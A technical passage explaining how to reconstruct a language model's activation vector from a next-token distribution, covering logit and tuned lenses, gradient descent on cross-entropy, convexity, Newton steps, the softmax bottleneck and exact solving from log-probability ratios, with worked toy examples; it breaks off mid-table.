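# Reconstructing an activation vector from a next-token distribution: gradient descent, top-k truncation and resampling

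## How a vector becomes a next-token distribution, and what it means to reverse this

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token, or piece of text, that could come next. The network represents the text internally as lists of numbers called activation vectors, and its final step at each position turns one of these vectors into the probabilities. Reconstructing an activation vector means reversing that step by finding a vector that would produce the given probabilities. The problem comes up in interpretability, the study of what a model's internal numbers represent, and in distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the output probabilities of another (the teacher).

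### From text to probabilities

A token is a piece of text, which can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of V tokens. For GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, V is 50,257. Newer models have larger vocabularies. The seven models used in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) have between 128,000 and 262,000 tokens.

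The network first replaces each token with a vector of d numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. Each layer computes a correction, partly from the vectors at earlier positions, and adds it to the current vector, so h_ℓ becomes h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ). The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation vector, and its length d is the hidden size. In the largest GPT-2, d is 1,600; in the seven newer models, it ranges from 2,048 to 8,192. An activation vector is therefore much shorter than the list of probabilities the network computes from it.

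Three operations turn the last layer's output vector, h, into next-token probabilities. The first is final normalization, which rescales h to a standard size. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the common RMS form as g = Γh / r(h), where r(h) is the root mean square of the entries of h and Γ multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain.

The model then multiplies g by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The score, or logit, of token v is the dot product w_v·g, where w_v is the token's row. It is large when g points the same way as the row and negative when g points the opposite way.

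Softmax then turns the V logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_v = exp(w_v·g) / Σ_u exp(w_u·g)

Every token gets a probability above zero, and the probabilities sum to one. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, because adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The last two operations can be written as p = softmax(Wg). The readout is the whole map from vector to distribution, which starts with the normalization when the input is h.

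Some models depart slightly from this. Khanbayov and Kurban's version allows a bias, a fixed number added to each token's logit. Other models pass the logits through a soft-cap, a function that squeezes large values toward a ceiling, and rebuilding the distribution requires applying it too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training system that applies each teacher model's own cap when rebuilding its distribution.

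### Reading earlier layers through a lens

Nothing in the readout requires its input to come from the last layer. An activation vector from halfway up the network also has d numbers, and the same normalization and the same W will turn it into a distribution. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 in 2020, in the post *interpreting GPT*, and called it the logit lens:

softmax(W norm(h_ℓ))

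At the last layer, this is the model's output, and *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) checked that the two match on every prompt in its experiments. At earlier layers, it is the distribution the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing. On GPT-2, the earliest layers often decoded to nonsense and later ones to words of roughly the right kind. In the middle of the network, the result was often already close to the final answer.

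It is a little surprising that W works on earlier layers. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a network could do the same computation while rotating its vectors at every layer, and W would then produce meaningless output for every layer except the last. The post's explanation is that each layer only adds to the vector, which makes it easy for training to keep the same coordinates across layers.

The coordinates do shift between layers, though. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens gave poor results on several model families. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B it systematically favoured some tokens over others, and its token frequencies, averaged over text, differed from those of the final layer by about 4 to 5 bits at most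 layers. (By the same measure, two Pythia models of very different sizes differ by 0.0068 bits.) To correct this, they introduced the tuned lens, which fits a matrix A_ℓ and an offset b_ℓ for each layer and decodes softmax(W norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)). They train A_ℓ and b_ℓ to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final output.

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, builds its matrix from derivatives instead. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, and this one records how much each coordinate of the last layer's vector changes when a coordinate of h_ℓ changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues compute it for the last layer's vectors at the same position and all later ones, then average over a thousand prompts to get one d-by-d matrix J_ℓ per layer. The lens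 computes softmax(W norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)). Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

These corrections give different results. One of Gurnee and colleagues' test prompts has the answer "red", which the model reaches by way of "Mars". The Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" as the layers go up. The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but returns fragments in the lower 58 percent of the network, while the tuned lens shows "red" from 38 percent of the way up and never puts "Mars" first. The tuned lens predicts the model's output best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens predicts it worst through most of the network. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review that Anthropic commissioned, offers a plausible reason: the tuned lens's fitted map picks up whatever later layers usually compute, whereas the tiny nudge used by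 the Jacobian lens is too small to set off that computation.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) showed on four open models that an average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them. In their analysis, the average favours directions whose influence grows from layer to layer and stays steady across token positions and contexts. *Sparse Readout Prism* reports that two lenses which differ only in the corpus used to fit them can give different tokens for the same hidden state. So a distribution decoded at an earlier layer depends on the lens as well as the vector, and working backwards from it requires knowing which lens produced it.

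### The inverse problem

The reverse task is to find a vector whose decoded distribution p matches a target distribution q, which assigns a probability to each of the V tokens. If q came from the model's own readout, the vector that produced it is an exact solution, though other vectors may also match. If someone wrote q by hand, an exact solution may not exist. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with d = 4,096 and V = 151,936, a distribution has 151,935 numbers free to vary while the vector has only 4,096, so most distributions have no exact solution and can only be approximated.

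How hard the task is, and what a solution means, depends on where the vector sits.

- **Just before the unembedding.** The unknown is g, and p = softmax(Wg). Only one matrix and a softmax separate the unknown from the target. Taking h as the unknown instead adds the final normalization.
- **At an earlier layer, through a lens.** The unknown is h_ℓ, and the lens formula turns it into p. The layers above ℓ never run. A vector that matches q under the lens can therefore yield some other distribution once someone puts it back into the network.
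- **At an earlier layer, with the rest of the network run forward.** The unknown is again h_ℓ, or the vectors that enter the first layer, and every remaining layer acts on it before the readout does. The post *Gradient Descent on Token Input Embeddings* works this way: it freezes the network, compares the output with a target distribution, and adjusts the input vectors to shrink the difference. Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) searched for prompts that would bring a model's output close to a chosen distribution, using either free vectors or real tokens, and found some distributions much harder to bring about than others.

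Recovering the text that the model was reading is a separate problem, although the literature often calls it "inversion" too. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) also starts from a vector of next-token probabilities, but uses it to predict the prompt, with a mapping learned from many pairs of prompts and distributions.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) deals with both problems. Its method first uses algebra to compress each distribution to about d numbers, which amounts to recovering g up to a linear transformation. A separately trained network then takes a sequence of these compressed vectors, one for each token the model generates, and writes out a guess at the prompt. All the uncertainty about the prompt is in this second stage. On one set of coding prompts to Llama 2 Chat, the method got the prompt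 exactly right 60 percent of the time, against 17 percent for the best earlier method.

Other work recovers text directly from hidden states, without using a next-token distribution. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that transformer language models map different input texts to different internal representations, and gave an algorithm that recovers the exact text from its representation. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) uses gradient descent to adjust a trial input until its hidden state matches the given one.

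A vector fitted to q can decode to q perfectly even if no prompt would produce that vector. Texts are discrete and vectors are continuous, so almost every list of d numbers corresponds to no text. These results therefore don't guarantee that a fitted vector leads back to a prompt.

### What people want such a vector for

One use of reconstruction is to test how much a lens readout retains. A researcher can decode a real activation vector, rebuild a vector from the distribution alone, and put the rebuilt vector in the original's place. Any change in the model's behaviour is a sign of what the readout lost. Gurnee and colleagues ran a related experiment without the rebuilding step. They split each vector representing a concept into a combination of 16 token directions from the Jacobian lens and a remainder. The 16 directions accounted for a median of 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance.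 Yet when the researchers swapped one concept for another along those directions, the new concept reached the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder. A rebuilt vector might therefore miss most of the original and still have much the same effect on which word the model outputs. This is an extrapolation, because a sparse combination of directions differs from a vector fitted to a full distribution.

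A second use is to build a vector that produces a chosen prediction. Existing tools mostly target one or two tokens at a time. For example, Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to think of a sport and swapped its "Soccer" direction for its "Rugby" direction, and the model answered "Rugby". Fitting a vector to a whole distribution would let the experimenter set the probability of every candidate token at once.

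The most practical use is saving storage. Khanbayov and Kurban calculate that for Qwen3-8B, the full set of logits at one position takes 303,872 bytes, while g takes 8,192, about 1/37 as much. The same distribution can be computed from g and W. Large distillation systems already rely on this. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes saving the teacher models' last-layer vectors and recomputing the logits during training, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the same approach.

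Both systems save the vector while they still have it, so they don't need inversion. Inversion is useful when only the probabilities are available, as when a company offers its model through an interface that returns only log-probabilities. In that case, the short description also reduces the number of queries. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Nazir and colleagues estimate that they need around 4,600 log-probabilities per position, while the earlier method used all 100,277.

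### A toy readout

A readout with two dimensions and four tokens is small enough to work by hand. Let d = 2 and V = 4, call the tokens A, B, C and D, and give them the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so that they point east, north, west and south. The toy has no normalization step, and the vector is g itself. Take g = (1, 0.5):

| Token | Row of W | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
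| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.718 | 0.509 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1.649 | 0.309 |
| C | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.368 | 0.069 |
| D | (0, −1) | −0.5 | 0.607 | 0.114 |

The exponentials add up to 5.341, and dividing each by that total gives the last column (which sums to 1.001 because of rounding). Token A has the highest probability because g aligns most with its row, and C, whose row points the opposite way, has the lowest.

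## Gradient descent on the cross-entropy

Gradient descent reconstructs the vector by repeated correction. It decodes a trial vector, compares the decoded distribution p with the target q, and moves the vector in the direction that shrinks the mismatch fastest. When the unknown is g, the vector just before the unembedding, the method has guarantees that optimization in machine learning usually lacks. (Descending on h, before the final normalization, forfeits some of them, as a later section explains.)

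### The procedure

1. Choose a starting vector g. Zeros are a natural choice, because they decode to equal probabilities for all tokens.
2. Decode g by computing the logits Wg and applying softmax, which gives p.
3. Compare p with q by computing the cross-entropy, L = −Σ_v q_v log p_v.
4. Compute the gradient, Wᵀ(p − q). This is a list of d numbers pointing in the direction in which L rises fastest.
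5. Replace g with g − ηWᵀ(p − q), where η is the step size.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop once the gradient is shorter than some tolerance.

Each round multiplies by W twice, once to get the logits and once to get the gradient. For Qwen3-8B, this takes about 2.5 billion arithmetic operations, which is little work for a modern GPU.

The lowest possible cross-entropy is the entropy of q, −Σ_v q_v log q_v, rather than zero, and it occurs only when p equals q. Subtracting this entropy gives the KL divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ_v q_v log(q_v/p_v), which is easier to interpret because a perfect match gives zero. Minimizing either measure leads to the same vector because the entropy of q is fixed. With natural logarithms, both are measured in nats.

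### The gradient and the curvature

By the definition of softmax, log p_v = w_v·g − log Σ_u exp(w_u·g). The last term is the same for every token and goes by the name logsumexp(Wg). Putting this into the cross-entropy, and using the fact that the q_v sum to one, gives

L(g) = logsumexp(Wg) − q·Wg

The derivative of logsumexp(Wg) with respect to g is Σ_v exp(w_v·g) w_v / Σ_u exp(w_u·g), which is Σ_v p_v w_v. This is the average of the rows of W, with each row weighted by its token's decoded probability. The derivative of q·Wg is the same average weighted by q. The gradient is the difference between the two:

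∇L = Σ_v p_v w_v − Σ_v q_v w_v = Wᵀ(p − q)

Each update therefore moves g towards the rows of tokens with too little probability and away from the rows of tokens with too much.

Differentiating once more gives the Hessian, the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves:

∇²L = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W = Σ_v p_v (w_v − w̄)(w_v − w̄)ᵀ

Here w̄ is the average row under p, and the right-hand side is the covariance matrix of the rows when a token is drawn with probability p_v. These are standard facts about softmax. *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (2026) derives softmax and diag(p) − ppᵀ as the first and second derivatives of logsumexp, and *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair to steer model outputs. The Hessian does not depend on the target q, so the curvature at a given vector is the same for every target.

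### The toy, step by step

The target q is the distribution from the first section, (0.509, 0.309, 0.069, 0.114), and we treat the vector behind it as unknown. The rows point east, north, west and south, so the average row under q is (0.509 − 0.069, 0.309 − 0.114), or about (0.440, 0.195). The starting vector (0, 0) decodes to a probability of 0.25 for each token, which makes the average row (0, 0). The gradient is therefore (−0.440, −0.195), and a step of size 1 moves g to (0.440, 0.195).

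| Updates | g | Decoded A, B, C, D | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.250, 0.250, 0.250, 0.250 | 0.248 |
| 1 | (0.440, 0.195) | 0.367, 0.287, 0.152, 0.194 | 0.074 |
| 2 | (0.665, 0.298) | 0.428, 0.296, 0.113, 0.163 | 0.026 |
| 5 | (0.911, 0.430) | 0.490, 0.303, 0.079, 0.128 | 0.002 |
| 10 | (0.987, 0.488) | 0.506, 0.307, 0.070, 0.116 | 0.00005 |

Over ten updates, the descent approaches (1, 0.5), the vector that produced the target, and the cross-entropy falls from 1.386 to 1.138, which is the entropy of q.

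### One minimum, where the average rows agree

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Any point where the slope of such a function is zero is a global minimum. The Hessian of the loss L is a covariance matrix, so the curvature along a direction u is the variance of the scores w_v·u. A variance can't be negative, so L is convex. If gradient descent reaches a point where the gradient is zero, it has therefore minimized the loss, wherever it started. L stays convex if the logits have a bias, but not if they are soft-capped. A soft-cap bounds the logits and therefore the loss, and a convex function on an unbounded space can be bounded above only if it is constant.

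At the minimum the gradient is zero, which means

Wᵀp = Wᵀq

The average row of W under the decoded distribution equals the average row under the target. This gives d equations, far fewer than the V equations in p = q. The descent therefore uses q only through the d numbers in Wᵀq, so one could compute them once, discard q and still find the same vector.

If every q_v is positive, the loss reaches a minimum at a finite g. Otherwise, it might keep falling as g grows without limit. Suppose g moves a long distance t in a direction u. The logsumexp term grows roughly like t times the highest score, max_v w_v·u, while q·Wg grows like t times the average score under q. Because q gives every token some weight, the average is below the highest score unless all tokens score the same along u. The loss therefore rises without limit in every direction that affects the distribution.

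A softmax over fixed rows is an exponential family, so fitting g to q solves the same equations as estimating such a family's parameters from data. For a family with no redundant parameters, *Maximum likelihood estimation in log-linear models* (2011) shows that a finite estimate exists, and is unique, exactly when the observed average is in the interior of the rows' convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In the toy, the hull is the square with corners at the four rows, and the average (0.440, 0.195) is well inside it. *On the Geometry of Discrete Exponential Families* (2009) covers averages on the boundary, where no finite vector satisfies the equation. Targets with exact zeros can have averages on the boundary, which is one of the complications of keeping only the top k tokens.

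"No redundant parameters" means here that the differences between rows, w_v − w_u, span all d dimensions. Moving g in any direction then changes some ratio of probabilities, so the loss has positive curvature everywhere and only one vector minimizes it. If the differences don't span all d dimensions, g can move in directions orthogonal to all of them without changing p, and gradient descent leaves the starting vector's component in those directions unchanged.

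### How large a step is safe

A step that is too long overshoots the minimum. A standard choice that avoids this is a step size of 1/M, where M is a number that the curvature never exceeds in any direction. Each update then lowers the loss until the gradient is zero. Finding M requires bounding the Hessian over all possible vectors.

Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that the softmax Jacobian, diag(p) − ppᵀ, multiplies a vector's length by at most 1/2, and that this is the smallest constant that works. Much of the earlier work had assumed a constant of 1. Nair's bound implies that the curvature of L is at most ‖W‖²/2, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, so a step size of 2/‖W‖² is safe.

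For a real vocabulary, a different bound is tighter. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) proves the same constant from the fact that a quantity confined to an interval of length ℓ has a variance of at most ℓ²/4. This fact can also be applied directly to the rows. For any unit vector u, the scores w_v·u lie in an interval no longer than D, the largest distance between any two rows. The curvature is therefore at most D²/4, so 4/D² is a safe step size.

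In the toy, ‖W‖² is 2 and D is 2, so both rules give the step size in the table, 1. On a large model the rules give different step sizes, because ‖W‖² grows with the number of rows and D doesn't. ‖W‖² is at least V/d times the mean squared length of a row, and V/d is 37 for Qwen3-8B. If all the rows had the same length, the rule based on distances would allow steps at least 18 times longer than the rule based on ‖W‖². A component shared by all rows increases this ratio, since it adds to ‖W‖ and cancels out of every distance. Such a component is likely in practice. Khanbayov and Kurban cite earlier work finding that training drives unembedding rows towards a common direction.

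### Why plain descent is slow

The direction of highest curvature limits the step size, so the error shrinks more slowly along directions of lower curvature. Near the minimum, one update of size η multiplies the remaining error along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. In the toy example, the curvature at (1, 0.5) is 0.470 along the diagonal (1, −1) and 0.298 along (1, 1), so a step of size 1 removes 47 percent of the error along the first and 30 percent along the second. The two curvatures differ only mildly, and ten updates were enough.

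Real readouts are much more uneven. If a model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens, the covariance of the rows mostly reflects the differences between those few, and it's close to zero in most of the d dimensions. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of the output distribution with respect to vectors at intermediate layers. On GPT-2 Small, the largest curvature was around ten million times the smallest. At that ratio, plain descent would need on the order of ten million updates to make substantial progress along the direction of least curvature. The figure doesn't apply directly to g, because it includes the effect of the layers in between. In the two 8-billion-parameter models they tested, the ratio fell by a factor of 3 in one and 40 in the other between the early layers and three-quarters of the way up, so it may be smaller for the readout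 itself.

Slow convergence is a problem for recovering the original vector, but not for matching the distribution. Suppose g is still off by one unit along a direction whose curvature is 10⁻⁶. The resulting KL divergence is about half the curvature times the squared error, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ nats, so the decoded distribution is right for any practical purpose. The gradient's length is only 10⁻⁶, and a loose tolerance would have stopped the descent long before. A small gradient therefore doesn't mean that g is close to the original vector.

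### Adam and Newton steps

Adam, the usual optimizer for neural networks, keeps a running average of the gradient and of its square for each coordinate, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Coordinates with small gradients then move about as fast as coordinates with large ones. This helps when the steep and shallow directions of the loss line up with the coordinates. At (1, 0.5) in the toy example, those directions are the diagonals and both coordinates have the same curvature, 0.384, so rescaling individual coordinates can't separate the two directions. Adam's first update from (0, 0) also moves both coordinates the same distance, although one gradient entry is more than twice the other.

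With a fixed learning rate, Adam can keep oscillating around the minimum, so people usually reduce the rate over time. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* does this with a cosine schedule and also clips large gradients. It optimizes an input embedding to minimize the squared distance between hidden states, so it is more useful as a guide to settings than as evidence about this problem.

Newton's method corrects for the unevenness by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian. This lengthens the step in shallow directions and shortens it in steep ones, even when those directions don't line up with the coordinate axes. In the toy example, starting from (0, 0), the first Newton step reaches (0.880, 0.390), the second reaches (0.993, 0.493), and the third is within 0.0001 of (1, 0.5). Plain gradient descent was still off by 0.013 after ten updates.

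Newton steps can overshoot when they start far from the minimum. At (3, 3), tokens A and B share almost all the probability and the loss is nearly straight along the diagonal, so dividing by the tiny curvature moves the vector to about (−33, −34). Halving the step until the loss falls prevents this. The Hessian may also have no usable inverse. Park and colleagues often had this problem when the probability was concentrated on a few tokens, so they added a small constant (0.005 in their experiments) to the diagonal of the covariance matrix.

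Forming the covariance matrix also takes many operations, about Vd² + d³. Park and colleagues avoid forming it by using the conjugate gradient method, which solves the linear system using only products of the matrix with a vector. Each product needs one multiplication by W and one by Wᵀ, and they found 20 rounds sufficient. By these counts, the method would need about 100 times fewer operations on Qwen3-8B. They reduce the computation further by computing the covariance from only the 20,000 most probable tokens of about 262,000, with very little error. They use this routine to steer a vector towards a concept, and replacing the concept direction in the linear system with the step Wᵀ(q − p) turns it into an inversion method.

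### Targets that no vector can match

The results so far guarantee that gradient descent finds the best vector, but the distribution it decodes to may still be a poor match for q. A distribution q is reachable only if log q equals Wg plus a constant for some vector g, which is almost never true of a hand-written q. In the toy example, the logits of A and C always add up to zero, and so do those of B and D, so every decoded distribution has p_A p_C = p_B p_D.

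The target q = (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) breaks that rule, with 0.16 on one side and 0.01 on the other. Its average row is (0, 0), because A cancels C and B cancels D. The best vector is therefore (0, 0), which decodes to 0.25 for each token and leaves a KL divergence of 0.193 nats. A zero gradient with a KL divergence above zero shows that a target is unreachable.

Averaging reachable distributions can easily produce such a target by accident. The vectors (2, 0) and (−2, 0) each decode to a reachable distribution, but the average of the two distributions is (0.395, 0.105, 0.395, 0.105), and the best fit to it is again (0, 0). Park and colleagues proved that, in general, the vector that minimizes the weighted KL divergence from two decoded distributions has an average row halfway between theirs when the weights are equal. They describe the resulting distribution as a linear mixture of the two,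 and in their language-model example the midpoint does keep the candidates from both contexts. The toy example shows that this can fail, because the average rows always mix linearly but the probabilities do so only if the mixture is reachable. Averaging the vectors instead always gives a reachable distribution, but it is a different blend that favours tokens plausible in both contexts.

A distribution taken from another model is usually unreachable too, since that model has its own W. This general limitation is called the softmax bottleneck, after *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017). If we stack a model's log-probabilities for many contexts into one matrix, the matrix's rank (the number of independent rows) is at most d + 1. If the true distributions of language have a higher rank, the model must get some context wrong. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson,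 Hewitt and colleagues checked this limit on the largest GPT-2, where d is 1,600. The estimated rank levelled off at 1,600 as they added contexts.

Finlayson and colleagues also used the condition Wᵀp = Wᵀq to work out how the bottleneck affects individual tokens. In their example, d is 1 and the three tokens have the rows 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29. The target (0, 0.70, 0.30) and the output (0.33, 0.50, 0.17) have nearly the same probability-weighted average row, so a third of the probability goes to a token that should have none. Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. After the word "Taylor", the model gives the fragment "Sw" a higher probability than "Hanson". They think this is probably because the row for "Sw" resembles the row for "Swift", the top candidate.

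How much this matters in practice is less clear. A rank limit shows that some error exists but not how large it is, so *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (2019) studies the lowest achievable cross-entropy instead. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) argues that the bottleneck doesn't restrict which token can be most probable, so a model that always outputs its top token loses nothing in principle.

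The most encouraging measurement comes from *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026). Izzo counted which tokens follow about 84,000 stretches of text in the training data of Pythia, a family of open models. Izzo then fitted a free vector of 2,560 numbers to each of these distributions, together with a shared unembedding matrix, by minimizing the cross-entropy. The fit was much closer than the output of even the largest trained Pythia model, which suggests that natural next-token distributions need fewer dimensions than the bottleneck argument assumed. But Izzo fitted the matrix to the targets too, whereas W is fixed in an inversion, so the result doesn't show that a given model's W would fit them as well.

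For an unreachable target, the KL divergence at any vector splits into two parts:

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p*) + KL(p*‖p)

Here p* is the distribution at the minimum. The formula holds because q and p* have the same average row and, apart from a constant, the loss depends on the target only through that row. The first term of the formula is the irreducible error. Gradient descent can reduce only the second term, so in effect it fits p*, which is reachable.

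### Other losses

If q is reachable, any sensible measure of mismatch is zero at the same vector, and the choice of measure affects only how easily a search finds it. For unreachable targets, the choice also changes which vector the search is looking for. Two common alternatives to the cross-entropy are the reverse KL divergence, which swaps p and q, and the squared error between the logits Wg and target logits z. log q determines the logits only up to an additive constant, so we set z to log q minus its mean, and we must also subtract the mean from each column of W.

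| Loss | Gradient with respect to g | Heaviest penalty | Convex in g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, Σ q_v log(q_v/p_v) | Σ (p_v − q_v) w_v | Too little probability on tokens that q favours | Yes |
| Reverse KL, Σ p_v log(p_v/q_v) | Σ p_v [log(p_v/q_v) − KL(p‖q)] w_v | Probability on tokens that q makes unlikely | No |
| Squared error, ½‖Wg − z‖² | Wᵀ(Wg − z) | Large logit errors, on any token | Yes |

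The reverse KL divergence can't be convex when every q_v is positive, because it never exceeds the largest value of log(1/q_v), and a convex function that is bounded above is constant. In the toy example with a more extreme target, q = (0.49, 0.01, 0.49, 0.01), the forward KL divergence has a single minimum at (0, 0), which spreads half the probability over B and D even though the target gives them only 1 percent each. The reverse KL divergence has two minima, near (3.7, 0) and (−3.7, 0), which put about 95 percent of the probability on A and C respectively. Which minimum gradient descent finds depends on where it starts, and from (0, 0) it doesn't move, because the gradient there is zero by symmetry. The forward divergence's behaviour is usually called mode-covering, and the reverse divergence's is called mode-seeking.

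The reverse KL divergence also has a small gradient when the starting point is bad. Each term of the gradient is multiplied by p_v, so a token with almost no decoded probability has almost no influence, even if the target assigns it a high probability. For the earlier target produced by (1, 0.5) and a starting point of (−6, 0), where C has 99.5 percent of the probability, the forward gradient has length 1.45 and the reverse gradient has length 0.035.

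Training experiments also support using forward KL. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small models to imitate larger ones using forward or reverse KL, with two learning rates and with text written by either the teacher or the student. In their main comparison, average accuracy on three reasoning tasks stayed between 71 and 73 percent with forward KL and ranged from 35 to 72 percent with reverse KL. However, they adjusted a whole network's weights, so their results support using forward KL to optimize a single vector only by analogy.

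Squared error on logits is convex and has constant curvature, but it weights every token equally, so an error of 1 in the logit of a token with a probability of one in a billion counts as much as the same error on the top token. In a toy example with target (0.6, 0.3, 0.0999, 0.0001), token D is so unlikely that its log-probability dominates the fit. The least-squares vector is (0.90, 4.00), which gives B a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.3, with a KL divergence of 1.51 nats. Minimizing the cross-entropy gives (1.30, 0.90), which decodes to (0.54, 0.36, 0.04, 0.06) and reduces the KL divergence to 0.10 nats. With 150,000 tokens, most of them very improbable, the tail would influence the least-squares fit even more.

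Cross-entropy is therefore the safer default for hand-made, averaged or borrowed targets. It is also the only one of the three losses that stays finite when q contains zeros. Squared error is the better choice when q is known to come from the model's own readout, because Wg = z then has an exact solution that a linear solver can find without gradient descent.

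## Solving for the vector exactly from log-probability ratios

Gradient descent weights each token by its probability, so rare tokens have little influence and convergence is slow. Taking logarithms removes this weighting. If the target q came from the model's own readout, the log of the ratio of any two of its probabilities gives a linear equation in g, and enough of these equations determine g without gradient descent.

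### From ratios to linear equations

Softmax divides every exponential by the same total, so the total cancels when we divide one probability by another. Taking the logarithm of what remains gives

log(q_v/q_u) = (w_v − w_u)·g

The left-hand side comes from the target and the two rows come from W, so g is the only unknown. If the logits have a bias, we first subtract the difference between the two tokens' biases from the left-hand side. The equation still holds for any two tokens that remain after truncation, because rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one doesn't change their ratios.

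Each equation fixes g along one direction, w_v − w_u. Since g has d coordinates, we need d equations with linearly independent directions. The simplest way to get them is to pick a reference token r and compare d other tokens with it, which takes d + 1 tokens in all. Let Δ be the d-by-d matrix with rows w_v − w_r, and let y be the list of log-ratios log(q_v/q_r). The system is then

Δg = y

In the toy example d is 2, so three tokens are enough. Tokens A, B and D have probabilities 0.509, 0.309 and 0.114, which give

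log(q_A/q_B) = (1, −1)·g = g₁ − g₂ = 0.499

log(q_B/q_D) = (0, 2)·g = 2g₂ = 0.997

The second equation gives g₂ = 0.499, and the first then gives g₁ = 0.998. The true vector is (1, 0.5), and the discrepancy comes from rounding the probabilities to three decimals. The recovered vector also gives the correct probability for token C, 0.069, which we didn't use to solve for it. Any three of the four tokens would have worked. The method would fail with three tokens whose rows lay on one straight line, because the differences between those rows would all be parallel.

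For Qwen3-8B, solving the system takes about 46 billion operations, equivalent to 18 rounds of gradient descent. Most of this work depends only on the choice of tokens, so if we use the same tokens for another target, we can reuse it and solve the new system in about 34 million operations.

With more than d + 1 tokens, there are more equations than unknowns. If q is reachable, some vector satisfies all of them. If it isn't, least squares finds the vector with the smallest total squared error, and the remaining error indicates how far q is from reachable. The squared-error fit from the previous section does this with the whole vocabulary, using the mean log-probability in place of a reference token's.

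### When the unembedding matrix is unknown

The log-ratios are useful even if we don't know W. They form the list y = Δg, where the matrix Δ is the same for every text. Nazir and colleagues prove this and use y itself as their compressed vector. In the toy example, comparing B and D with A turns g = (1, 0.5) into y = (−0.5, −1.5). Without Δ we can't convert y back to g, but y contains the same information in different coordinates.

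More data from the model's outputs can't remove this ambiguity. If we multiply every g by an invertible matrix M and replace W with WM⁻¹, all the logits stay the same. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) uses the cancellation of the softmax total to prove a converse. If two models with this kind of readout give the same probabilities for every input, and the differences between rows span all d dimensions, then an invertible linear map relates their vectors. We can therefore learn from y anything such a map preserves, such as whether one vector is the average of two others, but not lengths or angles.

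In theory, any d log-ratios with independent directions are enough, but Nazir and colleagues got better results with d + 100 randomly chosen tokens than with the first d tokens in the vocabulary. They think this is probably because some of the first d tokens have almost linearly dependent rows, in which case y loses part of g.

They also compared their compressed vectors with full distributions as input to a network that recovers the prompt. For Llama 2, the compressed vector had about 4,200 numbers instead of 32,000. Using a single next-token distribution, the network recovered 27.0 percent of held-out prompts exactly from the compressed vector, and an earlier network recovered 26.6 percent from the full distribution, with standard errors of 1.4 and 2.8 points. On two unfamiliar sets of prompts, the compressed version did slightly worse, with 9.1 against 10.5 percent and 4.1 against 6.3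 percent, but neither gap is large enough to rule out chance. These results are what we would expect if the compression discards nothing, but the test is indirect, because a text-recovery network might not use the discarded information.

### The threshold on real models

The d + 1 rule assumes exact arithmetic, so Khanbayov and Kurban tested it on seven open models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta had already shown in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) that a model's outputs occupy only a d-dimensional space, so about d values determine the rest. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used the same fact in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

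At each of 64 text positions, Khanbayov and Kurban took k tokens, solved Δg = y by least squares, decoded the result and computed its KL divergence from the true distribution. They varied k from d/8 to 4d. When k was too small to determine g, they took the shortest vector that fitted. Before running the experiment, they predicted that the error would first reach zero at k = d + 1.

| Model | d | Smallest k with median KL below 10⁻⁶ |
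|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | 2,049 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2,560 | 2,561 (smallest k tested) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3,840 | 3,841 (smallest k tested) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 4,097 |
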